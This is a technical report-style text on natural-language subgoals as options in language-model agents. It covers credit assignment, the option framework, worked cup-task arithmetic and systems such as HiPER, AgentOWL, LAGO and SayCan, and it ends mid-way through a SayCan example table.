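# Natural-language plans and subgoals as temporal abstraction in language-model agents

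## Choosing actions on two time scales

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions in an environment, such as a simulated kitchen, a web browser or a folder of source code. The model produces text one small piece, called a token, at a time. Many of these agents work on two time scales. They write an intermediate objective in ordinary words, such as "clean the cup", then take several smaller actions towards it before writing the next one. The objective is a language subgoal, an ordered or branching set of subgoals is a plan, and the activity under one subgoal is a segment.

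Treating such a stretch as one larger choice is called temporal abstraction. AI researchers have worked on it since at least the early 1970s. In the 1990s, researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, formalized it under the name of options. The theory of options gave fairly definite reasons to expect faster learning, but not all of them apply to the way developers now train language-model agents.

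### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the short loop at the centre of such an agent, using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as the example. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message, which ends the loop, or a request to call a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls on a single request, and the prompt grows with each one.

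Bolin uses "turn" for the whole exchange from a user's message to the agent's reply. Research on training agents mostly uses the word for one pass through the agent's loop, in which the agent reads one observation and takes one primitive action. This report uses that second meaning from here on. A primitive action is the smallest choice the agent makes in its environment, such as one click, tool call or motor command.

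The smallest action an agent can take depends on its interface. In *ALFWorld* (2020), a text version of a simulated household, an agent types commands and reads descriptions of the results. The commands "clean", "heat" and "goto" each correspond to several lower-level movements in the visual simulator that the text version mirrors. A command that is a primitive action for an agent in the text version can therefore be a subgoal for an agent in the visual simulator.

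### A cup, twelve turns and one reward

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, a method for training two-level agents, illustrate the problem with an ALFWorld task: clean a cup and put it in a cabinet. The task falls naturally into finding the cup, cleaning it and putting it away. Suppose that an agent needs twelve turns:

- Turns 1 to 4: look on three countertops, then pick up the cup.
- Turns 5 to 8: walk to the sink, hold the cup under the tap, turn the water on, turn it off.
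- Turns 9 to 12: walk to the cabinet, open it, put the cup inside, close the door.

The agent receives a reward of 1 after turn 12 and nothing before that. This is an outcome reward, which is based only on the final result.

The even split into fours is a simplification, but a reasonable one. Peng and colleagues print a run in which their agent had to cool a cup instead of cleaning it. The three segments lasted four, two and four turns, and one of the last four turns repeated the command to open the cabinet. Their reward is also close to the one here. The agent gets 10 points for success, apart from small penalties, and each attempt is limited to 50 turns.

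### Return, critic and advantage

At each turn $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which covers everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent usually sees only part of this state. When it is standing at the first countertop, for example, it does not know that the cup is on the third. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore models the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step on incomplete information. The formulas below, however, use $s_t$ for the information available to the agent, which in practice is the text of its prompt.

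The action $a_t$ is a whole string of tokens. The environment executes a command only once the string is complete, so *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches each turn's reward to the last token of that turn's action. The agent's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training changes $\theta$, the weights of the language model.

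An episode is one complete attempt at the task, of $T$ turns. The return from turn $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from the last turn of the cup task is 1, and the return from the first turn is $0.9^{11}$, or about 0.31. The goal of training is to raise the expected return from the start of the episode.

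Two averages of the return do most of the work in what follows. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from there if it carries on with its present policy. The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then carries on as before. Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so many methods train a second network, or a second output of the same one, to estimate $V$. That estimate is the critic. The advantage is the difference between the two averages:

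$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than what the agent would have done on average in the same situation. For example, picking up the cup on turn 4 has a positive advantage, while going to look in the fridge has a negative one.

The policy gradient turns advantages into changes of the model's weights. In the form given by Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, it is

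$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights so that the action $a_t$ becomes more likely. The advantage sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. Actions that turned out better than average become more probable and the others less.

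All of this requires working out the advantage of turn 4 when the only reward arrives after turn 12. This is the problem of credit assignment, or finding out which earlier choices deserve credit or blame for a later result. It gets harder as episodes get longer, and language-model agents have long episodes. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) puts typical runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one set-up for repairing real software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Most of these agents have a flat policy, meaning that training treats them as choosing primitive actions turn by turn, with no separate level for subgoals.

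### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, asked what was the smallest change to this framework that would let an agent choose courses of action as well as single actions. Their answer was the option, which has three parts:

- an initiation set $\mathcal{I}$, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy $\pi$, which selects actions while the option runs;
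- a termination condition $\beta$, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

Their own example is opening a door. The option is available wherever there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it terminates when the door is open. "Clean the cup" fits the same mould. It may start once the agent is holding a dirty cup, its policy covers the business at the sink, and it ends when the cup is clean. (Whether a subgoal that a language model writes for itself really supplies all three parts is a separate matter.)

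An option's policy chooses each action based on the current state rather than following a fixed script, so if the first tap is dry, the agent can go to another sink without leaving the option. A primitive action is an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose from a set that includes both short and long options. Sutton and colleagues allow the termination condition to depend on everything that has happened since the option began, including how long it has been running, so an option can also time out.

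A second, higher-level policy chooses among the options. In the simplest arrangement, it picks an option, waits until that option terminates and picks another. At this level, the twelve-turn cup task takes three decisions, and each chosen option runs for four turns. Sutton and colleagues prove that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options becomes a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem whose actions can last for varying lengths of time. Learning methods that already existed for semi-Markov problems therefore apply directly to options.

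One of these methods is a version of Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is a step size. The new estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The version for options corrects one entry after each option has ended:

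$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\,\big]$$

Now $k$ is the number of steps the option $o$ took, $s'$ is the state in which it ended, and $r$ is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k$. The next value is discounted by $\gamma^k$ because $k$ steps have passed.

### Twelve episodes or three

In this example of the cup task, every estimate starts at zero, $\gamma = 0.9$ and, to simplify the arithmetic, $\alpha = 1$. The agent follows the same successful path in every episode.

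With one-step updates, the values of the first eleven turns don't change in the first episode, because the reward and the estimated value of the next state are both zero. Only turn 12's value changes, to 1. In the second episode, turn 11 leads to a state where the agent now expects 1, so its value becomes 0.9. In the third episode, turn 10's value becomes 0.81. The effect of the reward moves back one turn per episode and reaches the first turn in the twelfth, when that turn's value becomes $0.9^{11}$, or about 0.31. Kang's lecture notes, based on Sutton and Barto's textbook, show the same effect on a grid with a single rewarded square, where the one-step method strengthens only the last move before the goal.

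Now let the agent choose among three options of four turns each.

| Episode | Option whose value changes | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the cup away | $\gamma^3 = 0.73$ |
| 2 | Clean the cup | $\gamma^4 \times \gamma^3 = \gamma^7 = 0.48$ |
| 3 | Find the cup | $\gamma^4 \times \gamma^7 = \gamma^{11} = 0.31$ |

With options, the reward's value reaches the start after three episodes instead of twelve. That value is 0.31 in both cases, because the discount applies to each elapsed turn, not each decision. Options reduce the number of updates needed to propagate the value back, but the reward still comes after the same number of turns.

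Sutton and colleagues demonstrate this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They gave the agent eight ready-made options, each taking it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits, and computed values by repeated sweeps over the grid. With primitive actions, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep, so most cells still had a value of zero after two sweeps. With the hallway options, accurate values spread room by room and covered the whole grid in two sweeps.

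The goal in that test was a hallway, which favors options that lead only to hallways. When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with those options alone could never reach it, so the agent needed primitive actions as well. Both the test and the cup calculation also assume that the options already work. An agent that can already clean a cup takes three episodes to learn which option to choose, but one that has to learn how to clean the cup at the same time will need longer.

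### Whole-episode returns

The count of twelve against three also depends on the one-step update, and a great deal of training for language-model agents does not use it. The alternative is to wait until the episode is over and compare the return that followed each turn with the critic's estimate:

$$\hat{A}_t = G_t - V(s_t)$$

Under this rule, the first successful episode credits all twelve turns at once. With the critic still at zero, turn 1 receives 0.31, so options cannot make credit reach the early turns any sooner.

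Intermediate rules come close to the same result. The method of Schulman and colleagues, generalized advantage estimation, starts from the one-step surprise $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ and adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step estimate, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the whole-episode estimate. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the value Peng and colleagues use, turn 1 of the cup task would get $0.95^{11}$, or about 57 per cent, of its full credit in the first successful episode.

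The drawback is high variance, because the return that follows turn 1 depends on everything that happens in the next eleven turns, most of which has little to do with turn 1. If an agent goes to the right countertop first but later drops the cup at the sink, the failure counts against its good first move. If the agent succeeds in half of its episodes, and starting with the right countertop raises this to 55 per cent, it would take about 800 episodes of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error, with successes counted as 1, failures as 0 and no discounting. A delay of twelve episodes is small by comparison.

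Schulman and colleagues point out that the variance of the policy gradient generally grows with the length of the task, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of the others. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) isolates this effect in a proof sketch for a simplified setting where time steps are independent. In that setting, with whole-episode returns, the horizon length affects learning only through the amount of noise in the advantage estimates and the critic's training targets.

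One-step estimates are much less noisy because they look only as far as the next state, but their accuracy depends on the critic. If the critic wrongly rates holding a cup as worthless, picking one up earns no credit. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of bias worse than noise, because more data will average out noise, but a biased estimate can lead training to a poor policy however much data there is.

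Some popular methods don't use a critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) runs the same task several times and compares each run's score with the group average. If five of eight attempts at the cup task succeed, the average is 0.625, and each success scores 0.375 above it before rescaling. Every token in a successful run then gets the same advantage, including the tokens for needlessly opening the cabinet a second time. Zhang describes the opposite case, in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. GRPO assigns credit to the first turn immediately, but it does not distinguish that turn from any other.

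For agents trained in this way, temporal abstraction must help in some way other than carrying reward back in fewer episodes. It might do so by lowering variance. If the critic can estimate the value of the state when a subgoal ends, such as when the agent is holding the cup, then the credit assigned to the search for the cup need not depend on what happens later at the sink. A flat agent's critic could in principle do this at every turn, so the two-level agent gains only if its critic's estimates are better, or easier to learn, when the critic is given the subgoal.

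Options may also help agents explore. In Sutton and colleagues' four-room grid, agents learning by trial and error reached the goal much sooner when they had hallway options, even in the first episode. Faster updates cannot explain this early advantage, because the agents had not yet received any reward to carry back. An agent that commits to reaching a doorway probably covers more ground than one that picks a new direction in every cell.

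Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of reinforcement learning with several levels of decision, add that an agent can reuse an option in new tasks, and that people may find a sequence of meaningful steps easier to follow than a stream of motor commands. But a fixed set of options may rule out the best policy, which primitive actions can always express. Finding good options from scratch can also take more experience than solving the task without them, which they call a common pitfall. Existing knowledge can reduce the experience needed. A language model already has such knowledge, so it can propose "find the cup" in its first episode, before it has collected any reward.

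## What a language subgoal is, and whether it is an option

A language subgoal is an intermediate objective, written in ordinary words and meant to govern several primitive actions. Because the definition depends on the text's purpose, an agent that writes "clean the cup" but goes to the fridge instead still has a subgoal.

In some agents, the output format identifies which text is a subgoal. In HiPER, the method of Peng and colleagues, the model fills in three fields on every turn: a decision to keep or switch the subgoal, the subgoal itself, and one primitive action. If the model keeps the subgoal, it copies the text unchanged, and the next prompt includes it again.

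Many other agents reason in free text before each action, so a reader has to judge from the wording whether the text states a subgoal. "First I need to find the cup" does, because it sets an objective for the turns ahead, while "The cabinet is closed, so I'll open it" only explains a single action. Peng and colleagues observe that flat agents often do some planning in this text, but may still abandon a stage before finishing it or repeat actions that have no effect.

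An objective in words is also less specific than a target state. In many earlier two-level agents, the upper level gave the lower level one exact state to reach, such as a set of coordinates for every object. But infinitely many arrangements satisfy "put the red ball in front of the blue cube". *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) expresses this with a checking function $\Psi(s,g)$, which equals 1 if state $s$ satisfies instruction $g$ and 0 otherwise. A target state is the special case where only one state, or a small neighborhood around it, passes the check.

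A fixed script is not a subgoal either, because it sets the actions in advance, so the executor cannot go to another sink if the first tap is dry.

Finally, the upper level may steer the lower one with a learned vector that doesn't correspond to any words. Such a vector can serve the same purpose, possibly better, but it is not a language subgoal and a person cannot read it.

### Borderline cases

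"Heat the object" can be a subgoal even in ALFWorld, where "heat" is a single command. If the agent writes it while a potato is still across the room, the subgoal also includes fetching the potato and walking to the microwave. The subgoal ends when the potato is hot, which is easy to recognize.

"Explore the repository", a natural first step for a coding agent, has no end state in the files, because reading them doesn't change them. Only the agent's information changes, as listings and source code accumulate in its prompt. The phrase is still a language subgoal, because it is an objective that covers a run of tool calls. But it doesn't specify when to stop, so the agent needs a turn limit or must judge for itself when it has read enough.

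An agent may also replace a subgoal after one turn. For example, it may set out to find a cup and see it immediately, so a subgoal that was meant to last longer finishes early. An occasional short segment like this is harmless, since options can also end after one step. But if every segment lasts one turn, the agent is choosing a new subgoal for each action and there is no temporal abstraction. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), when an agent selects an option at every step, its upper level becomes an ordinary Markov decision process instead of a semi-Markov one. Training can push language-model agents into this pattern.

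### Instructions as actions

Agents whose upper level acts by issuing sentences predate today's language-model agents. Jiang and colleagues built one in a physics simulation where the agent pushes colored objects. The simplest version has 40 actions, one for each combination of five objects and eight directions. The tasks include ordering the objects by color and arranging four of them around a fifth. The agent receives a reward only when the objects meet every constraint of the task, which random pushing almost never achieves.

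The researchers trained the lower level first, without reference to these tasks. It receives an instruction, for instance to get a cyan rubber ball behind the green sphere, and earns a reward of 1 when a push makes the instruction true:

$$r_t = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \Psi(s_t,g)=0 \ \text{ and } \ \Psi(s_{t+1},g)=1, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

An untrained policy rarely earns any reward under this rule. Partial credit would help, but the distance between two sentences, unlike the distance between two positions, has no obvious definition. The researchers instead used hindsight instruction relabelling, in which a second program lists sentences that are true of a state the agent reached, and training replaces the original instruction with one of them. Suppose the agent was told to put the red ball in front of the blue cube but accidentally left a cyan ball behind the green sphere instead. The episode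 becomes a successful example of doing the latter. This works because Q-learning can learn from stored experience, including experience the agent collected while pursuing a different goal.

The upper level then learned to choose among 80 of these instructions, or 240 in a more varied environment. Each instruction ran for exactly five pushes. The same lower-level policy was used for three different tasks.

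Jiang and colleagues tested whether language itself mattered by training other lower-level policies on the same instructions in different encodings. One encoding compressed each sentence into a vector that preserved all of its information but not its division into words. They also tested generalization, first by holding back a random 30 per cent of the instructions, and then by training only on instructions without the word "red" in the first half and testing only on instructions with it there. The table gives the number of instructions completed per 100-step episode.

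| Encoding | Random split, training | Random split, test | "Red" split, training | "Red" split, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 21.50 | 21.49 | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Compressed vectors | 6.26 | 5.78 | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| Random actions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The sentence policy lost about 60 per cent of its performance when "red" appeared in an unfamiliar place, but it still did far better than chance. The policy with compressed vectors started from a much lower score and lost 90 per cent of it. In another test, giving each instruction its own arbitrary number worked as well as language, or better, when there were few instructions. It worked less well as the researchers added paraphrases, because the agent treated each one as a new goal. With an encoding that kept the words but not their order, the agent learned faster at first, then levelled off at around eight instructions per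 episode.

The two-level agent solved all three full tasks, and a flat agent solved two. Two other hierarchical methods, one that sets target states and one that learns its options from the task reward alone, learned no reasonable policy. These results come from three runs each. They are weaker evidence about language than the table suggests, because only the language agent had a program to check instructions, another to describe scenes, and a list of instructions that fit the tasks well.

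The table is better evidence because it compares policies that had the same supervision, but it may be evidence for structure more than for English. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation*, used the same simulated environment with 80 instructions, each in 18 phrasings. They argued that training is wasted on teaching a policy that many sentences mean the same thing. Their system translates every sentence into a learned binary code with slots for objects and the relations between them, and the policy receives only the code. This improved the success rate by 13.4 per cent. So a code without words can work better than sentences if it keeps their recombinable parts.

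Paraphrases improved learning for Jiang and colleagues but made it harder for Pang and colleagues. Relabelling may explain the difference, since it turns every extra true sentence about a scene into an extra training example.

### The case for calling a subgoal an option

The claim that language plans revive options has six premises:

1. A subgoal spans several primitive actions.
2. A closed-loop policy carries it out, choosing each action in light of the latest observation.
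3. There is a condition for starting it.
4. There is a rule for ending it.
5. The agent values its choices among subgoals, or models their results, on the subgoals' own time scale.
6. The agent reuses subgoals.

An option consists of a policy, a starting condition and an ending rule. Most of the hoped-for benefits also depend on values and reuse, which are not part of the definition. Language-model agents with an explicit subgoal level generally have subgoals that span several actions and a policy for pursuing them. Many also have an ending rule, but few state a starting condition. Agents that rely on prompting alone mostly learn no values over subgoals, and reuse varies widely. A subgoal can still partly match the definition of an option. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026), the formal definition of a skill is likewise a template that a given system may fill only in part.

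### The executor as the option's policy

The words "clean the cup" are not an option by themselves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an option as "not just a label", so an option should be compared with a subgoal together with the executor that acts on it. Peng and colleagues write their executor as $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the current subgoal. The executor picks an action every turn, and the subgoal usually stays the same for several turns, so the premises about span and policy both hold.

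The executor doesn't have to be trained with reinforcement learning to count as an option's policy. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that, in robotics, the policy can be a hand-designed controller, a motion planner or a policy learned from demonstrations. A prompted language model qualifies for the same reason.

One of three more serious objections is that the vocabulary of subgoals is open. The semi-Markov result of Sutton and colleagues assumes a fixed set of options, but a language model can write a subgoal that nobody has written before. Peng and colleagues give this as a reason why HiPER is "not a direct transplant of options to LLM agents". They keep temporal abstraction but replace the fixed set with open-vocabulary subgoals, and add their own method for assigning credit to the two levels.

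The objection is easy to answer in theory. HiPER caps the length of a subgoal, so the set of possible subgoals is finite. One can also treat the executor as a single option with a parameter, which can be a sentence. In *Agentic Robotics* (2026), an agent similarly invokes a general capability such as grasping and supplies parameters that fill in the details.

In practice, the set of possible language subgoals is far too big for the original algorithms. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ strings of ten tokens, and Q-learning over options needs the maximum value over all of them. The agent also has to recognize that what it learned about "clean the cup" applies to "wash the mug". Jiang and colleagues restricted their upper level to a short list of instructions because generating coherent sentences was hard to combine with reinforcement learning in 2019. Pretrained language models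 have largely removed that difficulty, and policy-gradient methods avoid the maximum because they only need to sample a subgoal and adjust its probability. The semi-Markov result still applies, but a language-model agent has to generalize across subgoals, whereas a tabular agent could keep a separate estimate for each one.

Another objection is that a language-model executor often reads the whole transcript, so its behavior under "clean the cup" can depend on something it read thirty turns earlier while pursuing another subgoal. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), the policy and termination rule of a "Markov option" depend only on the current state. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* and *Agentic Robotics* use broader definitions, in which an option's policy may take the history as its input.

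Another, more general reply is to count the whole transcript as the state. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* lists what a semi-Markov decision process requires: a set of states, a set of actions, an expected discounted reward for each state-action pair, and a well-defined joint distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. A language-model agent meets all four requirements if the executor's weights are frozen and the prompt keeps everything the agent has seen. The drawback is that a growing transcript never repeats. An agent that has cleaned a hundred cups is still in a new state, and it learns from those cups only as far as the model generalizes.

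The third objection is that the executor changes during training. Early on, "clean the cup" might take fifteen turns and usually fail, while later it might take four and usually succeed. This changes the joint distribution over outcomes and durations, so whatever the planner learned about the subgoal's value is out of date.

Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. Jiang and colleagues finished training the lower level before training the upper one. Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, trained many levels of options at once in a system called AgentOWL. To keep the higher levels stable, they discarded any episode that used a lower-level option with both too little training and too low a success rate. Without this filter, the agent generally needed more data or mastered fewer options, although the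 filter made no significant difference in one of the games they tested. HiPER trains both levels together and gives each its own learning signal. The training problem is real, but hierarchical methods without language already had it, so it doesn't distinguish language subgoals from options.

### Starting and stopping

HiPER has no explicit starting condition, so its planner may write "clean the cup" at any time, whether or not there is a cup. *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also has no initiation set, even though it defines each specialized language agent as an option. Each option has four parts: a specification of the agent's role, goal, tools and limits; a policy, which is a language model in a tool-calling loop; a termination condition; and a verifier that checks the result. A controlling agent looks for a suitable option by comparing the specifications with the job at hand.

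A language subgoal can be an option even if it can be issued in any state. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), a work on ordinary options, every option may start in any state, which is a permissible choice of initiation set. The planner then has to avoid pointless choices itself. A language model has learned from its training text that washing a cup requires having one, but it is much less likely to have learned whether the particular executor it is directing can turn on the tap.

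Some designers specify when a subgoal may begin. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), a robot system, each subgoal comes with the set of abstract situations in which the robot may start it. Symbolic planners are stricter. In the planning language that *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, an action can run only if certain propositions are true and certain others false, and the action's listed effects determine the next state. An initiation set specifies only where the agent may try something, and the attempt can still fail.

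Most two-level designs have a definite ending rule, and HiPER's closely fits option theory. On each turn the model chooses "keep" or "switch" given the current state and subgoal, and the probability of "switch" serves as the termination condition $\beta$. Jiang and colleagues stopped every instruction after five steps. AgentOWL's options end when a program detects that their goal has been met, or when time runs out.

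A subgoal can end without having succeeded. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* argues that, for options in general, termination alone cannot establish that the intended effects occurred. HiPER's "switch" decision could mean that the cup is clean or that the agent has given up on cleaning it, and the decision doesn't record which. Wu and colleagues' options terminate on completion, on failure or at an execution limit, and the verifier separately judges whether the result is valid.

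Some agents write a numbered plan at the start and never mark which step they are on. These agents have language subgoals, but the subgoals are not options, because nothing in the system determines when one ends and the next begins. An observer could divide the transcript into segments afterwards, but that would not give the agent a termination rule.

### Values and models over subgoals

Jiang and colleagues learned a value for each instruction in each state, and Peng and colleagues estimated the value of a state at the points where the agent switches subgoals. Many prompted systems do neither. The model writes a subgoal such as "find the cup" because it is plausible text, without estimating the return that would follow. Wu and colleagues never update their model's weights, so their controlling agent also learns no values over its options.

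The definition of an option does not require learning. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* treats options as an abstraction that can support reinforcement learning without depending on it. Subgoals can therefore still be called options when an agent has no learned values, but that agent does not get the benefit claimed for options, the faster spread of value in the cup example. Any advantage it gets from subgoals must come from something else, such as better exploration or a clearer prompt.

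An agent can also choose by looking ahead, which requires a model of what each choice would lead to. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), the language model itself predicts the next state. Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is one action. The search repeatedly follows a promising path to the edge of the tree, adds branches there, simulates what might follow and updates the estimated values along the path. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), this method let a 33-billion-parameter model outperform GPT-4 on block-stacking puzzles when GPT-4 reasoned step by step without a search.

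Errors in one-action predictions compound over a long task. Suppose that each prediction is right 95 per cent of the time, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the plan. A twelve-action plan for the cup task then succeeds with probability $0.95^{12}$, or about 54 per cent. A plan of three subgoals needs only three predictions, so it is more likely to succeed if each is right more than $0.95^4$, or about 81 per cent, of the time. Whether subgoal predictions are that reliable has to be tested, and probably varies by subgoal. For example, "the cup will be clean" is a safer prediction than any about the state of the repository after "explore the repository".

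*Combining Neural Networks and Tree Search for Task and Motion Planning* (2017) already included pseudocode for a tree search in which each branch is an option. The program finds where an option leads by simulating its policy in small time steps until the option ends. Instead of simulating these steps, *Tree of Options*, a 2026 system for the game Minecraft, has a language model suggest options and predict the state of the world after each one. Monte Carlo tree search looks for a good sequence, and the language model then writes code that carries out each option through primitive actions. The system performed substantially better than earlier language-model planners on long tasks made of several parts. Its likely weakness is that the model predicts results from general knowledge, so its prediction for gathering wood will be wrong if the code for gathering wood is bad.

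AgentOWL learns its model from what its own options do. Piriyakulkij and colleagues give the agent a series of goals, each a yes-or-no condition such as touching a certain object in a game. An option is a neural-network policy paired with a goal, and it ends when the goal is met. The policy can call options the agent learned earlier as well as primitive actions.

For each option, the predictive model estimates which goal conditions will be true when the option ends. A language model writes the parts of this predictive model as short Python programs, and the system adjusts their weights to fit observed transitions. The system also has a built-in assumption that an option usually affects only its own goal, which reduces how much data the predictive model needs.

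The agent trains a policy inside the model of the environment, where one step covers a whole option, and uses it to explore the real environment. It gradually hands control to a second policy that learns from real experience, so mistakes in the model have no lasting effect. If no existing option reliably gets the agent to a new goal, a language model picks an intermediate goal that the agent can already reach and that seems useful for getting to the new one. The agent then trains a new option to continue from there.

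Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested AgentOWL on three Atari games known to be hard to explore and on a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks. They counted an option as mastered once it succeeded in more than half of its last 100 attempts. For most of training, AgentOWL had mastered more options than three versions of deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network in place of a table of action values. The flat versions led early in some environments but then stalled because they never found a sequence of actions that reached the harder goals. The results are averages over three runs.

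AgentOWL could also recombine skills it had learned. When the researchers moved the starting point in the game Private Eye, its success rate on three goals it had already mastered fell to 2, 1 and 26 per cent. After they gave it one new option, for returning to the usual starting point, the rate rose to 100 per cent on all three goals with no further training on them. A single network trained on all the goals scored zero from the new starting point, but the comparison is uneven because that network had no equivalent of the extra option. The block-stacking test is fairer. AgentOWL and ordinary deep Q-learning both trained on 15 starting layouts, where they succeeded in 98 and 96 per cent of attempts. On a sixteenth layout, AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 attempts and deep Q-learning in 73.

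These results depend on considerable preparation. The researchers chose the Atari goals and ordered them by difficulty by hand, and they assume fewer than 100 goals. The agent reads a list of objects and positions instead of the screen. More importantly for language subgoals, AgentOWL's goals are conditions that a program can check. A model can learn how often an option leads to "touching the ladder" because every attempt has a definite result. For a subgoal such as "explore the repository", someone would first have to decide what counts as a result.

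### Reuse

In *Option Discovery Using LLM-guided Semantic Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Shek and Tokekar, 2025), a language model chooses subgoals for a robot, partly so that the robot can reuse the options it learns for them. HiPER has no stored option to retrieve when its planner writes "find the cup" in two different episodes. The same weights process the same words, so training on one episode can still improve performance in the other, but there is no separate option that anyone can inspect, test or delete.

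LAGO stores a specialized agent in its library of options when the agent succeeds at a job and is different enough from the existing ones. Wu and colleagues ran the system on streams of 50 software-repair tasks with three different controlling models, and 79 to 86 per cent of the options it ran came from the library. They caution that this measures how often the system retrieves an option, not how much the option helps. In a separate test on 50 tasks, the full system solved 30, compared with 28 when the researchers shuffled the content of the reused options and 24 without the library. Each of these rates has a margin of error of nearly 14 percentage points, so the test can't establish that the stored content was useful.

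*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable skills for language-model agents, distinguishes plans from skills. It defines a skill by an applicability condition, a policy, a termination condition and an interface through which other programs can call it, and it matches the first three to the parts of an option. A plan, in its account, usually applies to one session, and something else has to interpret it before anything happens. By that standard, most language subgoals are plans. Turning them into skills doesn't automatically help. The survey cites a benchmark in which curated skills raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3. The self-written skills tended to contain advice that was wrong or too specific to the task they came from.

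## How robots carry out subgoals given in words

A language model can propose a sensible step that the robot cannot perform in its current surroundings, which is known as the grounding problem. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022) gives the example of a user who has spilled a drink and asks a kitchen robot for help. A language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is useless if the kitchen doesn't have one or the robot can't operate it.

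Listing the robot's abilities in the prompt solves only part of the problem, because what the robot can do changes from moment to moment. A robot that is good at picking up apples still can't pick one up when none is in view.

### Scoring skills for usefulness and feasibility

Ahn and colleagues built SayCan for a one-armed mobile robot with a fixed library of skills. Each skill has a short description (such as "find a sponge"), a policy that moves the robot, and a value function. The reward is 1 if the skill succeeds and 0 if it fails, with no discounting, so the skill's value in the current state is the probability that it will succeed from there.

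SayCan chooses each step as follows:

1. The language model reads the user's instruction and the plan so far.
2. It gives each skill's description a probability of being the next line of the plan. It only scores descriptions on the list, so it can't propose a vacuum cleaner.
3. The value function estimates, from what the robot's camera shows, how likely each skill is to succeed.
4. The program multiplies the two numbers and picks the skill with the highest product.
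5. The robot runs that skill, the program adds its description to the plan, and the cycle repeats until the choice is "done".

For an instruction $i$, a state $s$ and a skill $k$ with description $\ell_k$, the rule is

$$\text{score}(k) = p(\ell_k \mid i)\; p(\text{success} \mid s, \ell_k)$$

Multiplying the two assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress at all.

Suppose that the user has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. The numbers here are invented.

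| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

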